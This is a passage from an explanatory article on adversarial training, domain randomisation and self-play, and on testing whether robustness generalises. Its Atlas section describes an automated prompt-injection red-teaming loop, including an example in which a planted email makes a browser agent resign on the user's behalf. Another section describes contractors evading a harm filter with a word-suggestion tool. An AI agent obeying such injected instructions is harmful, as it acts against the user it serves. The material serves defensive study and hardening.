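Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a penalty proportional to the square of the distance, so their opponent can move an example any distance. A heavy penalty makes the worst change easy to find, but the examples then hardly move and the model learns little more than it would from ordinary training. A lighter penalty permits damaging changes but makes the search approximate again. They also show that searching separately for each example is wasteful, because two examples may move far when swapping their destinations would have shortened the total distance. They coordinated the moves and got better results than standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical properties.

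**The share of hard examples** depends on how much ordinary performance the developers are prepared to risk. Mądry and colleagues replaced every training photograph with its attacked version. Many later projects use a loss called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered photograph to β times a measure of how much the attack changes the model's output. Raising β gives more weight to resisting attacks.

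The network's size also limits what it can learn. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training had produced accurate classifiers of the same size. Separating classes with a margin around every example takes a more complicated boundary than separating the examples alone.

Most of the extra computation comes from the search, since each search step needs another pass through the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a ten-step search makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Faster methods usually take a single large step, but this training can collapse, leaving a model that resists the single-step attack and almost no other. *Catastrophic Overfitting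 is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs. With a safeguard added, all four runs succeeded, reaching 50.45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. In a second strong test, the result was within 0.1 points of a model trained with a multi-step search, so much of the extra computation may be avoidable, at least for a small network.

### Gains and costs in image recognition

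RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. Every model is tested the same way, so old and new models can be compared. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8. The last column gives the lowest accuracy any known test has produced, which may come from an attack designed for that model.

| Model | Ordinary photographs | AutoAttack | Lowest known result |
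|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The 2017 method | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Leading model, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The 2024 model with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

An ordinary network that classifies 95% of photographs correctly gets every one wrong after the attack. The method of Mądry and colleagues raised accuracy under attack to 44%, and the leading model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, reaches almost 74%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first on the leaderboard. MeanSparse, a component that other researchers added to the finished model, seemed to make it more resistant, but the advantage disappeared under an attack adapted to that component. A score on a standard test can therefore overstate resistance even when the test is strong.

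The improvement since 2017 took a lot of data and computing. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, whereas the leading model trained on 300 million synthetic ones, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a range of smaller models to see how resistance to attack grows with network size and the amount and quality of the data. They predict from the trend that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available. That figure extends the trend about a billion times beyond the largest model, so its exact value means little, but it suggests that more computing power alone won't solve the problem.

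Some of the remaining error comes from the test itself. In a small study, people labelled only about 90% of the attacked photographs correctly, because the rest no longer looked like their original labels. An attack might alter a photograph of a horse until people no longer agree that it shows a horse, but the test would still count "horse" as the only correct answer. A limit of 8 keeps most photographs recognisable but not all, so a model trained on photographs attacked within that limit learns some wrong labels.

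Resistance usually costs ordinary accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the leaderboard's models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or similar design.

| Photographs and limit | Average loss of ordinary accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), limit of 8 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), limit of 8 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), limit of 4 | 8.5 |

For about half of the matches, Bunzel had no figure for the exact design and used a similar one. Among exact matches, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The comparison figures also came from networks that other people had trained with different settings, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap. The leading model scored 93.68%, so the loss can be much smaller than average, but that model was trained on 300 million extra photographs.

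In all these results, the attacker makes the same kind of change at test time as the opponent made in training. The results therefore measure the gain only on the simulated challenge, and a model that withstands changes of up to 8 may still fail in fog.

### Opponents that learn

In robotics, the opponent can be a second agent that learns alongside the robot. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots while an opponent pushed them. They reasoned that an error in the simulator often has the same effect as an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, an extra force at the robot's feet opposes its movement. A robot that can cope with well-aimed pushes should therefore cope with many simulator errors that nobody has listed.

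The two agents play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If μ is the robot's policy, ν is the opponent's policy and R is the robot's total reward, the aim is

max over μ of min over ν of R(μ, ν).

This is the earlier min-max objective with the signs reversed, because training maximises a robot's reward but minimises a classifier's loss. Unlike δ, which is a single change to a single photograph, ν is a policy that reacts to what the robot is doing at each moment.

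The robot practises against a fixed opponent, then its policy stays fixed while the opponent learns to make it fail, and the cycle repeats. Pinto and colleagues warn that a robot facing an opponent that never changes could overfit to that opponent's pushes. The strength of the pushes also matters. With zero force, this is ordinary training, but a very strong opponent can knock the robot over every time, so that it never learns to walk.

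The opponents learned sensible tactics. In one task, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. When the cart was still and the pole was leaning, the opponent pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, the opponent pushed the pole in the direction of travel, forcing the cart to speed up and risk leaving the track. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have recovered by slowing down.

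Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five simulated machines, using different random starting points. The table gives the reward of the best policy for each machine when nothing was pushing the machine.

| Machine | Trained without an opponent | Trained with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
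| One-legged hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Two-legged walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Ordinary performance was about the same for three machines and 7% to 8% better for the other two, whereas in image recognition this kind of training usually reduces it. The researchers then changed the weight of the machines and the friction of the ground, and the policies trained with an opponent generally kept more of their reward. Neither weight nor friction had varied in training, so this result is better evidence of transfer than a test with more pushes would have been. But every test took place in the same simulator, and none of the policies controlled a physical robot.

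*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still builds on the same two-player game. In theory, training should end at an equilibrium where neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that this equilibrium is usually hard to find, and makes the game easier to solve by also rewarding both agents for varied behaviour. If training stops before reaching the equilibrium, the robot has practised only against the opponents it happened to meet. Go programs that learn by playing themselves have a similar weakness, and one response is to train against a population of different opponents.

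### People searching for failures in a text filter

Text has no natural equivalent of limiting the change in each colour value to 8, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence while a complete rewrite can preserve it. When a program searches for failures by altering text, somebody therefore has to check whether the right answer has changed.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used people for both jobs. Working mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they built a filter for a story-writing model. The model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and the filter had to reject any proposal in which a character was injured. The researchers trained the first version of the filter on 166,210 labelled examples drawn from fan fiction.

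The researchers then attacked and retrained the filter in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter missed, which gave 1,492 training examples. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and the researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that also got past the filter. In the third, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower it, which gave another 4,904 examples. These 18,910 examples replaced ordinary ones in the final training set, which was the same size as the first, so they made up about 11% of it.

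The researchers measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find one new failure.

| Method of attack | First filter | Final filter |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. The training doubled the time it took to find a failure, but a contractor with the tool could still find one in about 26 minutes. The remaining failures also seemed less serious. One researcher rated a small sample without knowing which filter each example had got past. The worst example for the first filter made it clear that a character had lost a hand, while the worst for the final filter only implied that somebody's father had died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had. So the times depend on who is searching,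 and a more skilled attacker might need much less than 26 minutes.

Performance on ordinary examples didn't measurably change. On 100,033 new examples not written as attacks, each version of the filter missed two or three of 2,447 injuries, a difference too small to show whether one version is better. All the versions were set to be very cautious and rejected about a quarter of the harmless examples.

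There was no clear sign of over-specialisation either. Examples that got past the final filter got past the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of its weaknesses existed before the extra training. Developers who keep their old models can easily make this comparison, but it covers only the kinds of failure that the attackers look for.

### The training loop for the Atlas browser agent

Contractors who need half an hour for each failure can't produce as many attacks as a widely used agent may face. OpenAI's post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an automated version of the same process. ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker hides in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent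 will obey it instead of the user.

The loop has three main parts:

- **A trained attacker.** OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections, rewarding it when an attack succeeded.
- **A simulator.** Before settling on an attack, the attacker can submit a draft. The simulator runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise the draft. It can do this several times.
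- **Retraining.** OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the best attacks, giving priority to those that the current agent fails to resist. The attacker then searches for weaknesses in the new version.

In one example, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says the attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and has found strategies that human testers and outside reports had not.

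This attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, while outsiders see only what the agent does. That should help the attacker find more failures, but an outsider may still think of an attack it never tries. Unlike the colour values of a photograph, the text an agent might read has no defined limit, so nobody can state precisely which attacks the training covers.

The post gives no success rates for attacks before or after retraining, so readers can't calculate how much the loop has helped. It also doesn't report whether the retrained agent became more likely to ignore legitimate instructions in emails and web pages, which is how over-specialisation would probably show up. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It treats retraining as one layer of protection, alongside monitoring and asking the user to confirm before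 actions such as purchases.

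## Training across randomised simulated worlds

In domain randomisation, the simulator picks the difficulties at random, so training needs no opponent. Developers often choose it when they expect the simulator to be wrong but can't tell exactly where.

### How the training works

Developers choose which properties of the simulator to vary. For a car that has to stop at a line, these might be the friction between tyres and road, the car's weight and the delay before the brakes respond. Developers set a range for each property, such as friction from 0.4 on a wet road to 0.8 on a dry one. At the start of every *episode*, or attempt at the task, the simulator picks a random value from each range and keeps it until the episode ends. The policy usually isn't given these values directly. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average reward over many episodes.

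If π is the policy, w is one simulated world, P is the distribution that the ranges define and R(π, w) is the reward the policy can expect in that world, the aim is

max over π of E [ R(π, w) ], with w drawn from P.

The worst-case version, which is the min-max objective of adversarial training applied to worlds, is

max over π of min over w in W of R(π, w),

where W contains every world that the ranges allow. The average depends on how often each world comes up. The minimum depends only on which worlds are possible, so one very rare world can determine the whole policy.

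### A braking example

The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by 2 × friction × 9.81, where 9.81 m/s² is the acceleration due to gravity. At 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, this gives:

| Surface | Friction | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.8 | 6.4 m |
| Wet road | 0.4 | 12.7 m |
| Ice | 0.2 | 25.5 m |

Suppose the policy is a fixed rule that brakes at a set distance from the line, and crossing the line costs far more than braking too early. After training on friction from 0.4 to 0.8, the rule brakes 12.7 m ahead. On ice, it crosses the line at about 7 m/s and stops 12.7 m past it. This failure doesn't show up in its training score, because it stops in time in every simulated world.

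Widening the range to include a friction coefficient of 0.2 makes the car safe on ice. However, the car then brakes 25.5 m ahead on every surface, four times the distance a dry road requires. This worsens its ordinary performance, and drivers behind it may not expect it to brake so soon.

How far the braking rule moves depends on the objective. Suppose only one simulated world in 100 has ice. Braking at 25.5 m instead of 12.7 m prevents an overshoot in that world and wastes 12.7 m of road in each of the other 99. Under the average objective, the rule shifts to earlier braking only if the penalty for an overshoot is more than 99 times the penalty for braking early. Under the worst-case objective, it shifts however rare the ice is.

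A policy with memory can avoid this choice by estimating the friction first. Hard braking slows the car by 7.8 m/s each second on a dry road but only 2.0 m/s on ice. If the car brakes hard for a fifth of a second when it is 28 m from the line, it loses about 1.6 m/s on a dry road and 0.4 m/s on ice. On ice it keeps braking and stops in time. On a dry road it releases the brakes, then brakes again about 5 m from the line. Gentle braking wouldn't distinguish the two surfaces, because even ice provides enough grip for it.

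If the worlds differ enough and the policy can remember what just happened, training can reward it for finding out which world it is in, so nobody has to program this test into it. The range of worlds still matters, because a policy trained only on friction values of 0.4 and above has had no practice in responding to 0.2.

### Object detection and the robot hand

In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For each training image, the simulator varied the textures, lights, camera position and other objects on the table. The detector's average error was about 1.5 cm on real photographs and 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated ones. That was accurate enough for a robot to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, many of them in heavy clutter.

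The researchers also removed one kind of variation at a time. Without other objects in the training images, the error rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm on real photographs of cluttered tables, but only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm when the object was alone on the table. Fixing the simulated camera in place increased the error less, and leaving out random image noise made almost no difference. Performance fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures. Training with clutter therefore mainly helped the detector handle clutter, while varied textures seem to have been necessary for it to work on real images at all.

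Choosing ranges by hand becomes difficult when there are dozens of properties. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI automated the choice with a method called *automatic domain randomisation*. It first trains a policy in a single simulated world, with properties measured on the real robot. Then, in some episodes, the program fixes one property, such as friction, at one end of its current range and draws the others at random. It runs the policy and records how many goals it reaches. Once the program has enough results for that end, it averages them. It moves the end outwards by a fixed step if the average is above an upper threshold, and back in if the average is below a lower one. In the other episodes, which are used only for training, it draws every property at random.

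The worlds therefore become more varied as the policy improves. Widening the ranges gradually saved time. When the researchers trained new policies on fixed ranges, learning took longer the wider the ranges were. But the program uses no real-world data after the initial measurements. It stops widening a range when the policy can no longer perform well, which may happen well short of real conditions or far beyond them.

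Akkaya and colleagues first tested the method on turning a block to a series of target positions. Each trial ended when the hand reached 50 successes, dropped the block or ran out of time. The table gives the average number of successes, with standard errors for the real hand.

| How the researchers set the ranges | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, two weeks of training | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
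| Automatically, two weeks of training | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| Automatically, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |

The first two rows are the fair comparison, because those policies had the same design and training time. They did about equally well in simulation, but the policy with automatic ranges had nearly five times as many successes on the real hand. The simulated test used the hand-set ranges, which the first policy had trained on and the second had not. By the researchers' measure of breadth, the automatic ranges after two weeks were about 1.6 times as wide as the widest that the first policy could handle. The third policy trained for much longer and with more computing power, so its results can't be attributed to its wider ranges alone. Each policy had only ten trials on the real hand.

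Ranges tuned manually for one machine can stop working after the machine is modified. In the team's previous project, a policy trained on similar manually set ranges averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. When the team ran the same policy again, it averaged 4.0, presumably because they had since modified the hand and the simulator.

A separate network estimated the block's position from camera images, and randomisation had an even clearer effect on it. In a version for the Rubik's cube, a network trained without randomisation misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation and by 129° in reality. With randomisation, the error rose to 6.5° in simulation but fell to a usable 7.8° in reality.

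The Rubik's cube was much harder to handle than the block. The team modelled its mechanics only roughly and relied on randomisation for the rest. Ordinary software worked out the solution, and the hand had to carry it out in 43 moves. After months of training and about 13,000 years of simulated experience, the best policy averaged 26.8 of the 43 moves. It completed half of the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. Those trials used a cube whose internal sensors reported the angles of its faces. When the policy had to rely on cameras for those angles as well, it averaged 12.8 moves and never finished the sequence.

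This policy had a memory, and the researchers looked for evidence that it was estimating the properties of its world, as the braking car could. In simulation, the first flip of the cube in a trial took about 5.6 seconds, and later flips took about 4 seconds. The policy slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory halfway through a trial and changed nothing else. They also trained a small network to predict the cube's properties from the policy's internal state. At the start of a trial, the network did no better than chance at predicting whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, but after the policy had handled the cube for a few seconds, it was right more than 80% of the time. It was much less accurate about the cube's weight, which probably matters less for turning the faces slowly.

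The team tested the policy on the real hand with held-out challenges, including a rubber glove, fingers strapped together and prods from a toy giraffe. The policy still made several moves under each condition, but the team didn't count successes, so the trials don't measure how much its performance dropped.

### How many worlds a policy needs

The robot-hand experiments concern how widely the worlds should vary. Games with generated levels let researchers measure how many different worlds a policy needs. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program lays out each level and places the objects and enemies. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones.

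In almost every game, agents trained on few levels overfitted strongly. They needed as many as 10,000 training levels to score about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so those with more levels saw each one less often. In many games they still scored better on their training levels than agents with fewer levels did on theirs, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to practice on some levels preparing the agent for others.

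They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. An agent moved on when it completed a level and went back to the first level when it failed, which is roughly how researchers had long trained agents on Atari games. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When the researchers shuffled the levels, they found from the scores that the agents had learned almost nothing general about the game.

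The figure of 10,000 isn't a rule for other tasks, because it varies between these games and larger networks did better on new levels with the same number of training levels. The new levels also came from the same program as the training levels, so the experiment tests new examples of familiar difficulties. It can't show how an agent would cope with a kind of enemy that the program never creates. In 2023, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, a work on choosing training levels, still reported significant gaps between training and test scores in all 16 games for PPO, a widely used training algorithm. Agents in that standard test train on 200 or 500 levels.

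### Driving policies that train against copies of themselves

Driving simulators also have to include other people, whose behaviour is harder to describe with a range of values than friction is. In *self-play*, copies of the policy being trained control the traffic. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a simulator for this kind of training, points out that the traffic improves along with the policy, so the situations get harder without anyone designing them.

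The largest demonstration is Apple's *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which trained one policy to control up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in each world of a simulator called Gigaflow. The simulator stretched, sheared and flipped eight artificial maps, added noise to what the policy observed, and gave each road user its own type of vehicle and handling. It also randomised the reward, penalising some drivers heavily for running a red light and others very little, so the traffic included cautious drivers, reckless ones and a few willing to drive against the flow. When controlling a road user, the policy received that user's settings but not the others', so it had to handle whatever the others did. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on a machine with eight graphics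 processors.

The researchers then ran the policy, without further training, on three established tests. All three were simulated.

| Test | Source of the scenes | How the other vehicles move | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Artificial towns with scripted hazards | Programmed rules | Several minutes |
| nuPlan | Recordings of real driving | A car-following formula, along the middle of the lane | 8–14 seconds |
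| Waymax | Recordings of real driving | A car-following formula, along the recorded paths | 8–14 seconds |

The policy beat the previous best result on each test, including results from systems built specifically for that test. It collided in 15 of 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined the Waymax collisions and blamed their policy for only five. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the policy's car, or the two were already touching when the scene began. The researchers were judging their own system, though they published videos of every incident.

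Waymax and nuPlan are better evidence of transfer than CARLA, because Gigaflow's training maps were variants of CARLA's. Their recorded scenes had real road layouts and sensor errors, such as missing traffic lights and obstacles that appeared at the last moment. The policy coped with these although its training contained no recorded driving and only simple noise. A policy trained on widely varied simulations can therefore transfer to real road layouts and faulty observations. The tests are much weaker evidence of how the policy would handle human drivers, because a formula controlled the surrounding cars and they couldn't react to the policy as a person would.

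They also leave out much of what a real self-driving car has to do. The policy received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly instead of having to detect them in camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that all earlier self-play driving work had this limitation, and trains a policy from simulated images instead. The Apple work's figure of more than 3 million km between incidents comes from Gigaflow's own simulation.

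In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia tried the same approach with the aim of using it in a real car. They trained policies on a detailed map of their city. In early experiments, cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds, so the researchers limited the available grip and drew each car's friction at random from 0.7 to 1.3. They also multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1. The policies received none of these values. Without the two random factors, the policies steered too much or too little in the CARLA simulator, where cars respond in a more complicated way, and made no meaningful progress.

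Even with this variation, the policies trained by Sisask and colleagues scored about 30 out of 100 on a standard set of CARLA routes, where Gigaflow had scored 93. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Sisask and colleagues used networks about a tenth of the size and trained them on 57 or 630 simulated years of driving, depending on the design, instead of Gigaflow's 9,500. But they traced many of the lost points to specific mistakes, some of which had little to do with the amount of training.

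In Sisask and colleagues' simulator, a red light was a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost reward for crossing it. In 16% of the 110 red-light offences they examined, the car drove round the line in the oncoming lane. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA also penalises a car that has passed the line but isn't fully in the junction when the light turns red. The policies also drove through stop signs when no other car was coming, because training never rewarded them for stopping. Randomising friction or steering can't correct these errors, because the line and the rewards were the same in every simulated world. Sisask and colleagues don't explain why Gigaflow, whose traffic lights apparently worked in much the same way, ran so few red lights.

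Self-play may not be essential either. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a driving policy that controlled only its own car in training with self-play versions that also controlled up to ten others. Average performance across six simulated tests was comparable, although the self-play versions had twice as many training updates. Adding perturbations, data augmentation or both to self-play didn't help. Those versions averaged 92.2 to 92.4, compared with 93.1 for self-play alone.

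Variety also doesn't ensure that a policy drives like a person. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, because a car trained to maximise its reward in traffic made up of copies of itself may be unpredictable to people. To address this, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) adds a small amount of human data. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) instead narrows the training by running self-play on a map of the city where the car will operate.

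### Language-model agents in synthetic tool environments

For an agent built from a language model, the properties to vary are the requests it receives, the tools it can use and the replies those tools give. Building working software for thousands of variations is expensive. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, avoided this by having a language model invent the whole interaction. They gave the model the rules of the task, descriptions of the tools and one example, and it wrote a new request, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the software's replies. A program then repaired formatting errors and discarded examples that used nonexistent tools.

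In one experiment, researchers started with 76 examples of office tasks that needed a single application, such as a calendar or a spreadsheet. They generated 30,000 synthetic examples from these and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on single-application tasks, using another language model to simulate the software and judge whether each attempt succeeded. Finally, they tested the model on OfficeBench tasks that needed two or three applications.

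| Training of the model | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 27.5% | 10.9% |
| The 76 original examples | 35.3% | 16.4% |
| The 30,000 synthetic examples | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Synthetic examples, then reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The success rate on tasks using two applications more than doubled, and on tasks using three it tripled, even though language models make many errors when they simulate software. But training and testing used the same office setting, and the researchers had aimed the synthetic examples at tasks with several applications. The improvement therefore shows transfer only to new tasks of a kind the agent had practised in simulation. Where more original examples were available, synthetic ones added less. Across three other tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 40.6 after training on 668 original examples and 42.6 after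 training on 15,000 synthetic ones, and its score on the shopping test fell slightly.

*LAM SIMULATOR* (Hoang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Salesforce, held back more of the environment. The researchers let agents practise on generated requests with working tools, and kept only the attempts whose final answer matched one calculated in advance. The agents then trained on these attempts, including some in which they had made a mistake and corrected it. For ToolBench, a test of general tool use, the researchers wrote 30 request templates and 57 tools of their own. The agents were very unlikely to have seen similar instructions or tools before the test. GPT-4o's pass rate rose by 4.1%, and Mixtral-8x7B's, which started lower, rose by more than 19.3%.

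GPT-4o improved far more, by 24.1%, on CRMArena, a test of customer-service work. Its practice had covered four of CRMArena's six kinds of task and 15 of its 25 tools. The two tests differ in other ways too, so the contrast doesn't prove that familiarity caused the larger gain, but one would expect such a contrast if much of the benefit is limited to tasks similar to those in training.

Developers cannot yet use results of this kind to work out how much variety is enough. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) find that researchers have good methods for checking whether a synthetic environment is correct, but have done much less to measure whether it is diverse, complex or faithful enough. Environments built by hand cover few scenarios, and existing environments are poorly suited to tasks with several agents. Environments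 written as code give reliable feedback, while those simulated by a neural network are easier to multiply, and Li, Jin and colleagues think the balance between the two could be much improved. They also call for research into how an agent's abilities grow with the number and range of its training environments. Cobbe and colleagues could measure this growth for their games by generating another 10,000 levels, but a developer who adds another 10,000 synthetic office tasks may only be rewording the same few problems.

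## Testing whether the gains hold outside the training scenarios

A model's score on its training scenarios shows only how well it has learned them. Developers also need to know whether the gain carries over to the real difficulty and what the training has cost elsewhere. The company that trained its road-sign model on simulated fog could find out with five tests, roughly in order of expense:

1. Clear photographs measure ordinary performance.
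2. New photographs with the same simulated fog show whether the model has learned to read signs in that fog or has memorised the training pictures.
3. Rain, snow and low sun, all kept out of training, show whether the gain extends to other difficulties and whether the model has become worse at any of them.
4. An adaptive opponent shows how much effort a determined attacker would need. For road signs, the attack might be a printed sticker.
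5. A trial on real roads in real fog, with a human driver in charge, shows whether the simulation was close enough to the real thing.

The company should run each test on both the fog-trained model and a control that had the same amount of extra training on ordinary photographs. It also needs enough test images. With 200 rain photographs, the 95% interval around the invented 8-point drop in rain is about 10 points either way, so the drop could be due to chance. With 1,000, it is about 4 points either way.

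Tests need to include each held-out difficulty at several strengths. Kang and colleagues found that a classifier seemed to resist an image-warping attack only when the warping was slight. If the company keeps adjusting its training until the score in rain improves, rain is no longer held out, and the company needs a new difficulty to test on.

The first four tests can't replace a trial under real conditions. For example, one of Suh and colleagues' writing assistants improved with simulated users but not with real people.

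### Laying the results out as a matrix

When developers have several training challenges and several tests, a table with one row per training challenge and one column per test challenge makes the pattern easy to see. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, published the figures for a good example. They worked with five detectors of deepfakes, which are pictures in which software has altered or replaced a face. They attacked the detectors in three ways, always keeping the change to each colour value within 9 on the scale of 0 to 255:

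- FGSM changes the whole image in one step, in the direction that most increases the detector's error.
- PGD takes several smaller steps, as described earlier.
- FPBA is designed for images of this kind and disturbs fine patterns of texture as well as individual pixels.

The researchers trained each detector from scratch on 80% ordinary images and 20% attacked ones. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the detectors misjudged, averaged over all five.

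| Attack used in training | Tested with FGSM | Tested with PGD | Tested with FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 99.6 | 85.8 |
| FGSM | 0.4 | 50.6 | 43.4 |
| PGD | 31.1 | 0.1 | 29.5 |
| FPBA | 32.1 | 52.3 | 1.4 |
| All three | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The attack success rate is close to zero in every cell where the training and test attacks match, so each detector learned to detect the attack it was trained on. In the other cells of those three rows, the held-out attacks still succeeded 30% to 52% of the time.

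The top row shows how often each attack succeeded without the training. A higher figure in the same column would be a sign of over-specialisation, but there are none here. The row for the model trained on the test attack shows what was achievable. Against PGD, training on PGD reduced the attack's success by 99.5 points, while training on FGSM reduced it by 49, about half the benefit.

Averages can hide these differences. Attacks on the PGD-trained detectors succeeded 20.2% of the time on average across the three tests, but the rate was not near 20% in any single test. Averaging over detectors can also hide how much they differ. After training on FGSM, one detector misclassified 7.9% of the PGD images and another misclassified 72.0%.

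Every attack in the bottom row was also in training, so the apparent success there doesn't show whether the detectors work on unseen attacks. To test this, Serrano and colleagues trained detectors on two attacks at a time and tested them on the third.

| Attacks used in training | Held-out attack | Images misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| PGD and FPBA | FGSM | 29.7% |
| FGSM and FPBA | PGD | 29.7% |
| FGSM and PGD | FPBA | 35.7% |

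Adding a second attack to the training helped a lot against PGD, which had succeeded about half the time after training on FGSM or FPBA alone. It hardly helped against FGSM. Against FPBA, training on PGD and FGSM together was worse than training on PGD alone (29.5%). The researchers kept the total share of attacked images at 20%, so training on two attacks meant fewer examples of each. Even so, more variety in training clearly doesn't guarantee better results on something new.

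The researchers made the test images by attacking ordinarily trained detectors, then showed the same images to the hardened ones. None of these figures therefore measures performance against an adaptive attacker, who would work directly on a hardened detector and probably do better than 0.1%.

### Difficulties that the training left out

Geirhos, Temme and colleagues gave an early demonstration, in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), that image-recognition networks can fail on a kind of distortion they weren't trained on. The researchers trained networks on distorted photographs and compared them with people. A network trained on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, recognised objects under that noise better than people did. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did no better than guessing under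 uniform noise (about 6% correct with 16 categories), although the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person.

A year later, Kang and colleagues measured how the strength of the training affects results on attacks that the training left out. They used photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. For each attack, they added up a classifier's accuracy at six attack strengths and divided the sum by the total of the best accuracies achieved by training against that attack. A score of 100 means the classifier resists the attack as well as classifiers trained against it, and 50 means it is half as accurate.

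The classifiers in the next table were trained on PGD attacks that could change each colour value by up to a fixed amount. The last column shows each classifier's average score against six other attacks, including warping and simulated fog and snow.

| Limit in training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Score on the trained kind of attack | Average score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
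| No attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a limit of 4, training on one kind of attack helped against all of them. Between 4 and 16, resistance to the trained kind kept rising while resistance to the others fell. A developer who looked only at the trained kind would choose the limit of 16. The resulting model would score about 5 points lower on unforeseen attacks and more than 9 points lower on ordinary accuracy than one trained with a limit of 4.

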